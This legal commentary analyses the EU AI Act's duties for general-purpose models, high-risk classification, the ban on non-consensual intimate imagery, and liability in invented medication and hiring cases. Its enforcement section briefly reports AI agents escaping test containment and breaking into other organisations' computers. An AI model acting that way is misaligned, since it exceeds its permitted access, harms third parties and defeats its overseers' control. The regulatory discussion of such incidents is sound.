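The second tier covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, and is reviewing the threshold itself.

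Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release on the market or use. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The word "use" includes uses the provider does not permit. A developer therefore can't leave fraud out of its assessment just because its usage policy bans fraud. It also can't finish the assessment on the day of release, because people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is in use, according to the Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

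### Whether everyday reliance is a systemic risk

Suppose parents in the EU ask an assistant ten million questions a year about doses of children's medicine, and one answer in 10,000 leads to a harmful overdose. That would be 1,000 overdoses a year. Each case would resemble a pharmacist's mistake, but together they would be a serious problem. Whether Article 55 requires the developer to assess that risk depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

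According to the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on areas including public health and safety. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

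On a broad reading of the Act, the overdoses qualify as a systemic risk. They affect public health, and a developer that studies its logs can foresee them. A model's tendency to get doses wrong also spreads to every product built on it, unless those products correct it. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it doesn't require a single catastrophe. Recital 110 also supports this reading, because it mentions serious consequences for public health and lists a model's reliability and conditions of misuse as influences on systemic risk.

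A narrow reading starts from the word "specific". The danger of wrong doses isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because older and smaller models also get doses wrong, probably more often. The Act also refers to "public health" here but to "a person's health" in its definition of a serious incident, which suggests that the drafters meant different things. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the second tier as addressing large-scale harm. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

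The argument from "specific" is good but incomplete, because the trust people place in advanced models may be specific to those models even though wrong answers are not. People have less reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right, and they may find it harder to doubt one that writes persuasively about their own medical records. A developer could therefore face a systemic risk of excessive reliance even as its model's error rate falls.

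The narrow reading still fits scattered mistakes about doses better, and it is closer to how the Commission describes the law. The broad reading is more convincing for an assistant that fosters emotional dependence in millions of people or repeatedly encourages patients to stop treatment, since both come close to harmful manipulation. Regulators may move toward the broad reading. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that the panel's independent experts are planning work on harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a separate advisory body has discussed AI companions as a possible topic.

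The reporting duty can cover individual injuries even if they are not a systemic risk. An incident counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death. If a patient in Europe died after following a chatbot's schedule for stopping epilepsy tablets, as Bowen Wan's parents allege happened in Seattle, the provider of an advanced model would probably have to report it, although the provider might dispute that the advice led to the death. The Code gives providers ten days to report a death after they learn that their model was involved. Such reports could show the AI Office a pattern that no single family can see.

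### When another firm becomes the provider

Many companies adapt a model before they sell a product built on it. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 such a company becomes a model provider itself only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the adaptation must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

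Few companies will come near that limit. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a start-up would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ on its changes, which is twice the threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the start-up can't find out the original figure, it may use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for an advanced model. Even a company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

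Computing power is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could use very little of it to retrain a model to recommend a child's dose without first asking the child's weight. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a retrained model that offers harmful advice to a suicidal person because its new training left out psychological warning signs. They would keep the computing threshold but add a review of whether the change creates or increases a risk. The review is sensible, although small firms would find a fixed number easier to apply.

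The guidelines also leave a gap between the two European laws. A company that retrains a model to give medical advice could become a manufacturer under the product liability directive while staying far below the AI Act's threshold for counting as a model provider. It would then be liable for injuries even though it never had a provider's duty to document its changes. Hacker and Holweg want both laws to use the same test.

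They also argue that the original developer should generally not be responsible for risks that come only from how a customer applies the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limits. Testing the original and adapted models side by side can help show which company caused a fault. But the exception for known limits could cover many cases if the developer already knows from its logs how its model fails.

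A developer can avoid being the provider in Europe by excluding the EU market. Under the guidelines, the exclusion must be clear and unequivocal and cover products that other companies build on the model. If a firm sells such a product in the EU anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider. It must then produce documents about training it took no part in. It probably can't, so in practice the rule gives it a strong reason not to sell there.

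A licence that only partly excludes the EU is unlikely to count as excluding the market. Meta's policy for Llama 4 (2025) does not license the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it lets them use finished products that contain the models. An American firm could therefore sell them an app built on Llama 4, and Meta would have difficulty claiming that it had excluded the market.

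So a developer can pass on these duties by refusing to serve a whole market, but not by forbidding a particular use. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

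The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Answers about monitoring could give the AI Office evidence of how people rely on the models, if it asks about ordinary users as well as attackers.

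So far, most attention has gone to AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations' computers, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it had asked both companies about every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission also says that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, a platform for sharing software.

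Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models nevertheless apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This dispute matters less for everyday reliance, because the public can rely only on released models.

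The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or recalled a model yet. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. An open letter that Uuk describes calls on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The AI Office may lack the staff to do this quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

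Firms that build on a model can help enforce the Act by using the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that a provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The medication start-up could do this if the developer had hidden a known problem with doses. A parent can't use that channel, but can report a suspected breach by a chat assistant that the AI Office supervises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that since July 2026 the office has had sole responsibility for assistants whose provider also made the underlying model, which includes ChatGPT. The parent would still have to show that the assistant broke one of the Act's rules for systems, and a wrong answer alone may not be enough.

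## When a general-purpose system becomes high-risk or banned in the EU

Chapter V of the AI Act covers models, but the Act's strictest rules apply to systems. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists, so a provider can try to avoid that status by excluding those uses in writing. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that foreseeably produce certain sexual images and lack adequate safeguards, even if the provider did not intend this. A chat assistant that can compare job applicants and edit photographs has to be checked against both rules.

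### The uses that make a system high-risk

Annex III of the Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. A high-risk system is still legal, but its provider must manage its risks, document and test it, make human oversight possible and check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

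A general-purpose system's status depends on its intended use. Under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a system whose purpose includes none of the uses listed in Annex III can't be high-risk under that annex, and the provider must settle this before anyone uses the product. The draft's examples, which all assume that the provider intends the use described, show that the same assistant could be high-risk for one use and not for another.

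| Intended use | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **A recruiter has it pick the best five of forty CVs** | Yes | It evaluates candidates |
| **A recruiter has it schedule the interviews** | No | This is a narrow procedural task |
| **An applicant has it tailor a CV to a vacancy** | No | The employer has no part in this |
| **A judge has it apply the law to the facts of a case** | Yes | It assists a judicial decision |
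| **A tenant has it draft a court submission** | No | The tenant is a party to the case, not a judge |

The recruiter's case is almost identical to the draft's example of a tool that produces a list of the "top 5 candidates". That tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override its ranking, because they mainly work from it. Human review does not change the classification, since the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several AI agents, because the European Commission would assess them together.

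Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose little risk even though their use is on the list. To qualify, a system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. The provider has to document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate them from their personal data, never qualify, and this rules out most CV ranking. The exemption suits a tool that only files applications, but the provider of an assistant sold for almost any task can hardly claim that its task is narrow.

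Annex III doesn't cover the parent asking about fever medicine or the lonely widower. *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, by abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, explains that the list flags cases where a system classifies a person, for example for a job or a loan. That description doesn't fit critical infrastructure very well, but it helps explain why ordinary personal advice is missing. Medical advice can still become high-risk through medical-device law.

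### The Council's good-faith rule of 2022

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added some to its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. Under Article 4b of that text, a general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet requirements for high-risk systems, once the Commission had adapted them.

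Under Article 4c, a provider would be exempt from these duties if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. It would have to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that discovered or heard about misuse would also have to take proportionate steps to stop it.

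Read literally, those conditions would have made the exclusion almost useless for a public chat assistant, because any developer of one has reason to think that some recruiter will paste in CVs. A more practical reading would have required specific evidence, such as logs of many recruiters doing so. No court had to choose between the readings, because the final Act left the rule out. The Act instead sets separate duties for models, and Article 25 makes some customers responsible if they change a system's purpose. The Act doesn't say when a written exclusion is enough.

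### What paragraph 12 says

The Commission's draft guidelines try to answer that question in their paragraph 12, which concerns systems with several purposes, including general-purpose ones.

The European Commission lists contracts, terms of service and usage policies as evidence of a system's intended purpose, in addition to the materials named in the Act's definition. This helps developers, because they usually put their exclusions in usage policies. But it also means that a use permitted in the policy can count as intended.

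The paragraph then sets a two-part condition. The materials must present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and they must fail to consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. An advertisement promising help with anything meets the first part. A developer can avoid meeting the second by excluding the listed uses, but "consistently" means that an exclusion in one document is of little use if another document does not reflect it.

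If both parts are met, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies even if the developer never mentioned or considered hiring. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

Under the next clause, this applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Paragraph 10 of the same draft defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. The two provisions are consistent if foreseeability matters only after the developer has presented the system as suitable for everything. A recruiter who uses such a system to rank candidates is not misusing it, because the developer never excluded ranking from its purpose.

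Under paragraph 12, "merely asserting" in the terms that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the product's presentation, examples or positioning effectively provides for or promotes those uses. A developer that bars hiring decisions in its terms but shows its assistant comparing applicants in a promotional video would fail this test. Any limits must also be clear, concrete and coherent in all the materials. A general instruction to obey the law would probably be too vague.

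Under this paragraph, several current usage policies would not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all allow AI in hiring as long as a person reviews or supervises it. Human review doesn't change the classification, so these policies permit a high-risk use. To stay outside the category, the companies would have to forbid ranking applicants altogether, along with the listed uses in the other seven areas.

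Paragraph 12 doesn't require a developer to block a use or to monitor for it. If a developer forbids candidate ranking in every document, never advertises it, and then learns from its logs that thousands of recruiters do it anyway, its exclusion of that use would apparently still hold. Under the Council's 2022 rule, the developer would have had to act on what it found. The Commission's draft is therefore stricter with a developer that advertises such a use than with one that knows its customers ignore its ban.

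### Whether every general-purpose system is caught

Large model providers object that paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk, according to abeldantas, who represented a Portuguese technology cooperative at the forum's first meeting. They argue that a general model can be applied to any task, so it would count as high-risk just for being able to do a high-risk task, and general-purpose AI would no longer be a separate category.

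abeldantas replies that paragraph 12 depends on how a company presents its system, and that a company can stay out by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. Developers have already trained ChatGPT to refuse instructions for making bombs, so they can't say that they are unable to constrain their models.

The European Commission explains in a footnote that software for evaluating business tenders isn't high-risk merely because it could theoretically assess a self-employed bidder. Article 25 also suggests that capability alone doesn't make a system high-risk. It refers to general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, and this wording would have little purpose if they all were.

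DLA Piper notes, though, that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and thinks the standard for a valid exclusion may be high. Developers have chosen to sell most leading assistants as useful for nearly everything, so many of these assistants would be high-risk until the developers changed their policies or marketing.

Blocking these uses is harder than the comparison with bombs suggests. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually easy to recognise, but "which of these five people is the best fit?" could come from a recruiter or from a teacher choosing a debating team. Refusing every such question would turn away many harmless users, while a determined recruiter could get around a narrower block by leaving out the word "job". Under draft paragraph 12, developers need only set clear limits in the materials, so abeldantas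 goes further than the Commission in expecting them to block these uses. Even an imperfect block would be better evidence than written limits alone that a developer means its exclusion.

A stronger objection is that the Commission may be stretching the Act. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its materials, and a developer that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. The Commission could answer that a company that promises help with everything has promised help with hiring. That answer is persuasive for an assistant advertised to businesses for any office task, but less so for one sold to families for homework and recipes.

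Developers that don't want to treat their whole assistant as high-risk could sell two versions. One would exclude the listed uses, and the other, for employers or public bodies, would meet the full requirements. This would cost more, but it would give the recruiter a lawful product to buy.

### No final guidelines, and a later deadline

The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk rules were to take effect, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission help desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft in September. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of the year, while the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's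 *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not bind courts, but national authorities will probably start from them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI in medical devices and other products covered by certain safety laws to 2 August 2028.

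The regulation gives the lack of technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that stakeholders, including more than 110 EU-based businesses, also lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's own lateness helped speed up the amendment.

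The high-risk duties will apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore launch a simple CV-screening tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties by making no major changes, which would unfortunately leave applicants facing an ageing tool without the new protections. Chat assistants are less likely to stay exempt for long, because developers keep replacing the models inside them. The regulation doesn't say whether a new model counts as a significant design change, but a much more capable one very likely would.

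### When a customer becomes the provider

If a developer successfully excludes hiring from a system's intended uses, someone else may have to take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1)(c), a person or firm counts as the provider if they change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment agency sets up a chat assistant to score every application it receives, the agency has given the assistant a new purpose without changing the model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that organisations can become providers by using an off-the-shelf generative tool for a high-risk purpose, or by creating an agent to sift CVs.

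It is less certain that a recruiter who pastes forty CVs into the assistant one afternoon has changed its purpose. DLA Piper would probably say so, because in its view the user of a multi-purpose system decides what the system is for. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the *provider* intends, and one conversation doesn't change the product or its documents. Regular use would be harder to excuse, because Article 25(1)(c) doesn't require any change to the software, and a firm that screens applicants this way for every vacancy has in effect adopted a new purpose for it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when such use changes a system's purpose.

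Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the system was not already high-risk. Who must act as the provider therefore depends on what the developer has said about using the system for hiring.

| What the developer does about hiring | Who is the provider of the high-risk system? | What is the recruiter's firm? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sells the assistant for everything and excludes nothing** | The developer | A deployer |
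| **Excludes hiring in its terms but advertises it** | The developer | A deployer |
| **Excludes hiring clearly in all its materials** | The recruiter's firm, if it changes the purpose | The provider |

A deployer mainly has to use the system properly, for example by assigning competent people to oversee it and telling applicants that AI is being used. A provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A small recruitment firm can hardly do that for an assistant whose training it knows almost nothing about.

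The Digital Omnibus specifies the help that the original provider owes a new provider: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosure of known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider can be fined for not giving this help. But the European Union kept an exception for a provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. By excluding hiring, a developer can therefore make the recruiter's firm the provider and avoid having to help it.

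The exception is fair to a developer that really does not want this business, since it should not have to support a use it has forbidden, and the recruiter can buy a purpose-built tool instead. But Article 25 doesn't require the developer to make its statement in good faith or to check whether customers obey it. If the recruiter carries on, the rejected applicants lose the Act's protection in practice, because neither company has done the required work and an authority is unlikely to find out about a private conversation.

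A company that builds and sells a CV-screening product on someone else's model is the product's provider from the start. It must have a written agreement with the model's developer about the information and technical help it will receive, in addition to the model documentation that Chapter V requires. The agreement is required even when the general-purpose model has an open-source licence.

### How medical-device law infers purpose

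Medical device regulators have had to infer purpose for much longer. Their experience also matters directly for health advice, because an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs approval from an independent body. European law requires such approval for most software meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 takes a device's intended purpose from the label, the instructions, promotional material and statements, and the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the device's safety and performance. The AI Act's definition is very similar. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a competitor argued before the EU's Court of Justice that BioSemi's system for recording electrical activity in the brain was a medical device, although BioSemi did not sell it for medical use. The Court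 held that equipment for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if it is useful to doctors.

American law allows more evidence of what the manufacturer knew and did. The Food and Drug Administration can infer a company's "objective intent" from its statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. Since 2021 the rule has stated explicitly that such knowledge alone isn't enough when doctors use an already authorised device for an unapproved purpose. Without that limit, a manufacturer could face regulatory action simply because doctors had exercised their own judgement.

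A developer might state that its assistant isn't for diagnosis or treatment, but invite users to connect their medical records and see in its logs that thousands ask whether to change their medication. A European regulator would look mainly at the invitation and the rest of the company's materials. An American regulator could also consider the assistant's design and the logs. The American approach is closer to the Council's abandoned 2022 rule, because a company's knowledge of how people use its product can count against the stated purpose. It is also less predictable for developers, who can't be sure how much weight a regulator will give each piece of evidence.

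### The ban on systems that produce intimate images

EU legislators looked beyond a system's intended purpose when regulating some sexual material. The new ban in Article 5 covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if two things are true of a system intended for something else:

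- **The output is foreseeable.** The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features for users make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- **The safeguards are inadequate.** The system lacks reasonable and adequate technical measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

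Here, a system's capabilities count regardless of what the provider has said about it, whereas under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines they matter only if the provider has presented the system as broadly applicable. An image generator that can draw naked bodies and copy a face from a photograph could foreseeably combine the two. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a one-off result, but it would cover results from a prompt that works repeatedly for anyone who copies it from a forum. Most disputes about powerful general-purpose image tools are therefore likely to be about the safeguards.

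Recital 12 of the amending regulation explains what those safeguards should achieve. They are "reasonable" if they are reasonable for the particular system. They are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. The European Union gives examples from every stage:

- removing harmful material from the training data;
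- training the model to refuse;
- filtering what users ask for and what the system produces;
- restricting use and detecting abuse;
- letting people report material and acting on their reports.

The recital is a little less strict than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Neither requires perfection, but "demonstrably" suggests that a developer needs test results, including for foreseeable workarounds such as describing a naked body without using the word "naked". A usage policy can be one of the safeguards, but it can't replace the technical measures that the article requires.

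A developer's duties also continue after release. If users find a way around a filter, the developer must take reasonable corrective measures. If it runs the system on its own website, these could include following up on misuse and reporting it, as far as privacy law allows. This rule revives, in a much narrower form, the Council's 2022 idea that a developer should act on misuse it knows about.

Downloadable systems are harder to judge. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on the provider's release strategy, including open-source release. A developer can't update copies on other people's computers, but it can improve the next version or stop offering the old one. Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. If an amateur can remove a safeguard by following a short guide, a regulator might well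 consider the modification insignificant. The ban covers systems, but developers often release bare models, so whoever adds an interface to such a model may be the provider that has to install the safeguards.

The rule for deployers is narrower. A firm breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, whether or not it had to get around good safeguards to do so. A photographer who edits landscapes with a poorly protected tool does not break the ban, and neither does someone whose tool produces a forbidden image by accident. A private person who makes such images at home is not a deployer, so those cases fall under other laws, including criminal law.

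The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or edits that don't make an existing intimate image more explicit, such as changing the background. A system may make intimate images of people who consent, but if that is its purpose, the provider needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. The European Union also exempts some lawful work involving child abuse material, including police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

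Breaking any of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why legislators did not rely on purpose

The recitals describe the spread of "nudification" apps and the harm they do, but don't explain why intended purpose was not enough. One fairly obvious reason is that the maker of an app advertised for undressing people in photographs could avoid a rule based only on purpose by calling the app a photo editor. Such a rule would also miss general-purpose products like Grok, xAI's chatbot, which was sold as a general assistant but produced sexualised images of real people at users' request early in 2026.

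Another reason is that the victim, the woman in the photograph, has usually never used the system, so she hasn't accepted its terms or seen its warnings. The usage policy protects her only if the user obeys it, and a user who wants to humiliate her probably won't.

The Act also treats hiring differently because legislators wanted employers to be able to use AI under supervision. A system's purpose is a sensible way to identify the companies that must meet the extra requirements. By contrast, legislators saw no legitimate reason to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, apart from rare medical emergencies. A developer that prevents such images loses very little of value, as long as its filters don't also block medical pictures or ordinary swimwear photos.

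Finally, the harm from non-consensual intimate images is easier to define by its outcome. A filter can often recognise a naked body in an image, and a regulator can test how often a system produces one. A ranked list of five names, by contrast, looks the same whether a recruiter or a debating coach asked for it. An image still doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A developer of a general-purpose assistant can avoid this problem by refusing all realistic intimate images of identifiable people, but it has no equally simple rule for comparisons between people.

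## Two cases worked through under each law

Both cases below are invented, including their figures. They involve the same general-purpose assistant, whose developer also trained its underlying model. The first case ends in a physical injury and the second in a lost job.

### Case one: a medication schedule

Irene, who is 67, has rheumatoid arthritis. Her doctor has prescribed methotrexate once a week, and she takes four other medicines every day. She types the names and strengths of all five into the assistant and asks for a schedule. The assistant schedules methotrexate for every morning. Daily methotrexate can destroy the bone marrow, and after nine days Irene is in hospital. She survives with lasting damage and losses of $3 million.

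The developer's terms forbid users to rely on the assistant for medical decisions, and a line under the text box warns that it can make mistakes. However, the developer's television advertisement shows a family asking it about a rash, a cough and, in the last scene, when the grandmother should take her tablets. Its logs show two million conversations a year about doses. The label on Irene's methotrexate gave the correct instruction, "once a week", but she followed the schedule.

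### The risk-utility test in numbers

Suppose Irene lives in the United States, and the court treats the assistant as a product and the schedule as part of how the assistant works. Her lawyers propose a safeguard that would make the assistant refuse dosing questions about a list of dangerous medicines. The risk-utility test compares the harm this safeguard would prevent with its drawbacks.

One dosing conversation in a million leads to a serious injury, and each injury costs $3 million:

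expected harm = 2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $3 million = $6 million a year

The safeguard would save $3 million a year by halving the number of injuries, and it would cost $1.5 million a year to build and run. On these figures, leaving it out is a defect.

But the safeguard would also block 200,000 useful answers a year, for example to people asking whether to take a tablet with food. If each answer is worth $10 to the person asking, the loss is $2 million. That raises the full cost to $3.5 million, which is more than the safeguard saves, so leaving it out is no longer a defect, even though Irene's injury is the same.

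Her lawyers could then propose a better safeguard. Before writing a schedule, the assistant could ask how often the doctor told her to take each medicine. Suppose this safeguard costs the same to run and prevents as many injuries, but only 20,000 people give up before getting a useful answer.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Is leaving it out a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing, without counting lost answers** | $3 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
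| **Refusing, counting lost answers** | $3 million | $3.5 million | No |
| **Asking a question first** | $3 million | $1.7 million | Yes |

Irene needs only one reasonable alternative design. The developer therefore can't win just by showing that refusing would be too blunt.

A court could establish some of these inputs fairly well. The developer's logs show the number of conversations, and its accounts help show what a safeguard would cost to run. Pharmacists could review a sample of refused questions and estimate how many deserved an answer. The number of injuries a safeguard would prevent is harder to measure, because that requires a trial with real users.

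The $10 figure is little more than a guess, but it decides whether the refusal safeguard is worth its cost. The safeguard would be worth it if the figure were below $7.50 an answer. The loss from a refusal ranges from almost nothing, for someone who can phone a pharmacist, to possibly far more than $10, for someone with nobody to ask.

The injury rate is the least certain input. Conversations usually end before anyone takes a tablet, and a hospital has little reason to record who wrote the schedule. Even perfect records would leave doubt because there are so few injuries. If the true average is two independent injuries a year, about one year in seven would have none, and about one in seven would have four or more. Yet a true rate of 1.2 per million instead of 1 would raise the refusal safeguard's savings to $3.6 million, enough to justify it even at $10 an answer, and no court could distinguish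 those two rates using a few years of records.

Some juries would not need this calculation. The European Law Institute observes that the 1998 Restatement, which favours the alternative-design test, has not gained widespread acceptance among American states. Irene would have a good chance under the consumer expectations test, where the jury would decide whether an ordinary person expects an assistant advertised for questions about tablets to recognise a weekly medicine.

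### Warnings, advertising and Irene's share of the blame

Irene's claim about warnings is weaker than her claim about design. The line under the text box was a poor warning, but she would also have to persuade the jury that a better one would have changed what she did. The developer could cite the British advice trial as evidence that people often ignore warnings, which would help her design claim but hurt this one. A specific reminder beside the schedule that people with arthritis take methotrexate weekly might well have worked, but an assistant able to add it would probably not have made the mistake.

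The advertisement helps her case because its last scene shows almost exactly what she did. The developer can hardly call this use unforeseeable, or blame her much for breaking a rule that its own advertisement encouraged people to ignore. If the advertisement had shown only the rash and the cough, it would be weaker evidence about the danger of a wrong schedule.

Irene's best-documented mistake is that she didn't follow the label. If the jury gives her 30% of the blame, she recovers $2.1 million. If it gives her 67%, the driver's share in *Benavides*, she recovers $990,000 in some states and nothing in the many states that reject claims from people mostly at fault. The lower share seems fairer. She asked for a schedule because five medicines were confusing, and the developer had advertised its assistant for that kind of problem.

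### The same injury under the EU directive

If Irene lived in Munich and the developer first put the assistant on the EU market in 2027, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would apply. In a similar example from the European Law Institute, a phone app wrongly tells a woman with skin cancer that she needn't worry. The app is a product because the woman herself uses it, and the same reasoning fits Irene's assistant.

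The developer's ban on medical reliance can't limit her claim. A court would consider the ban only as part of how the developer presented the assistant, along with the advertisement, which far more people will have seen.

Irene's case would also be easier to prove. A daily dose of a weekly medicine is probably an obvious malfunction, which would lead the court to presume a defect. Under Article 10(3), a court also presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Bone marrow failure is a typical result of too much methotrexate. The developer could rebut these presumptions, for example with a transcript showing that Irene herself typed "daily".

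A court in Munich might not consider the 200,000 useful answers, because it is unsettled whether European courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks. If they may not, the figure that could save the developer from liability in America is irrelevant. If they may, the developer would have to prove the figure, since the court would already presume a defect.

A win for Irene might help other users of the same version. Under the European Union's recital 30, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This idea fits an assistant fairly well, since all users of one version get the same model. But the recital concerns products with an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so a court might not extend it to a chat assistant.

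Irene's failure to follow the label could reduce or eliminate her compensation, but the directive sets no percentage of fault at which she automatically loses everything. She has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A health insurer that paid her hospital bills could bring its own claim if national law or its contract transfers her rights to it.

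### Whether the AI Act covers the schedule

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses omits advice to patients, so whether the assistant is high-risk depends on medical-device law. The European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that consumer products and remote services can be high-risk by this route. But under the draft, medical-device law still defines what counts as a device, and the draft gives no example of a chatbot.

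The advertisement therefore matters again, as evidence of the assistant's purpose. A schedule for one patient's prescriptions informs her treatment, so the last scene suggests a medical purpose, while the terms suggest a non-medical one. Without that scene, the developer could more easily argue that the assistant offers only general health information. A regulator could reasonably treat the assistant as a medical device, though that would be a bold step because people also use it for homework and recipes.

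The danger to Irene does not by itself make the assistant high-risk under the Act. Danger does matter when software is part of a regulated product. The Commission gives the example of a program whose purpose is to save energy in a household gas appliance. The program is still a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak. Irene's assistant could do comparable harm, but it isn't part of any regulated product.

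If the assistant is a medical device that needs independent approval, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Medical-device law applies already, so the developer would be breaking it by selling the assistant without approval.

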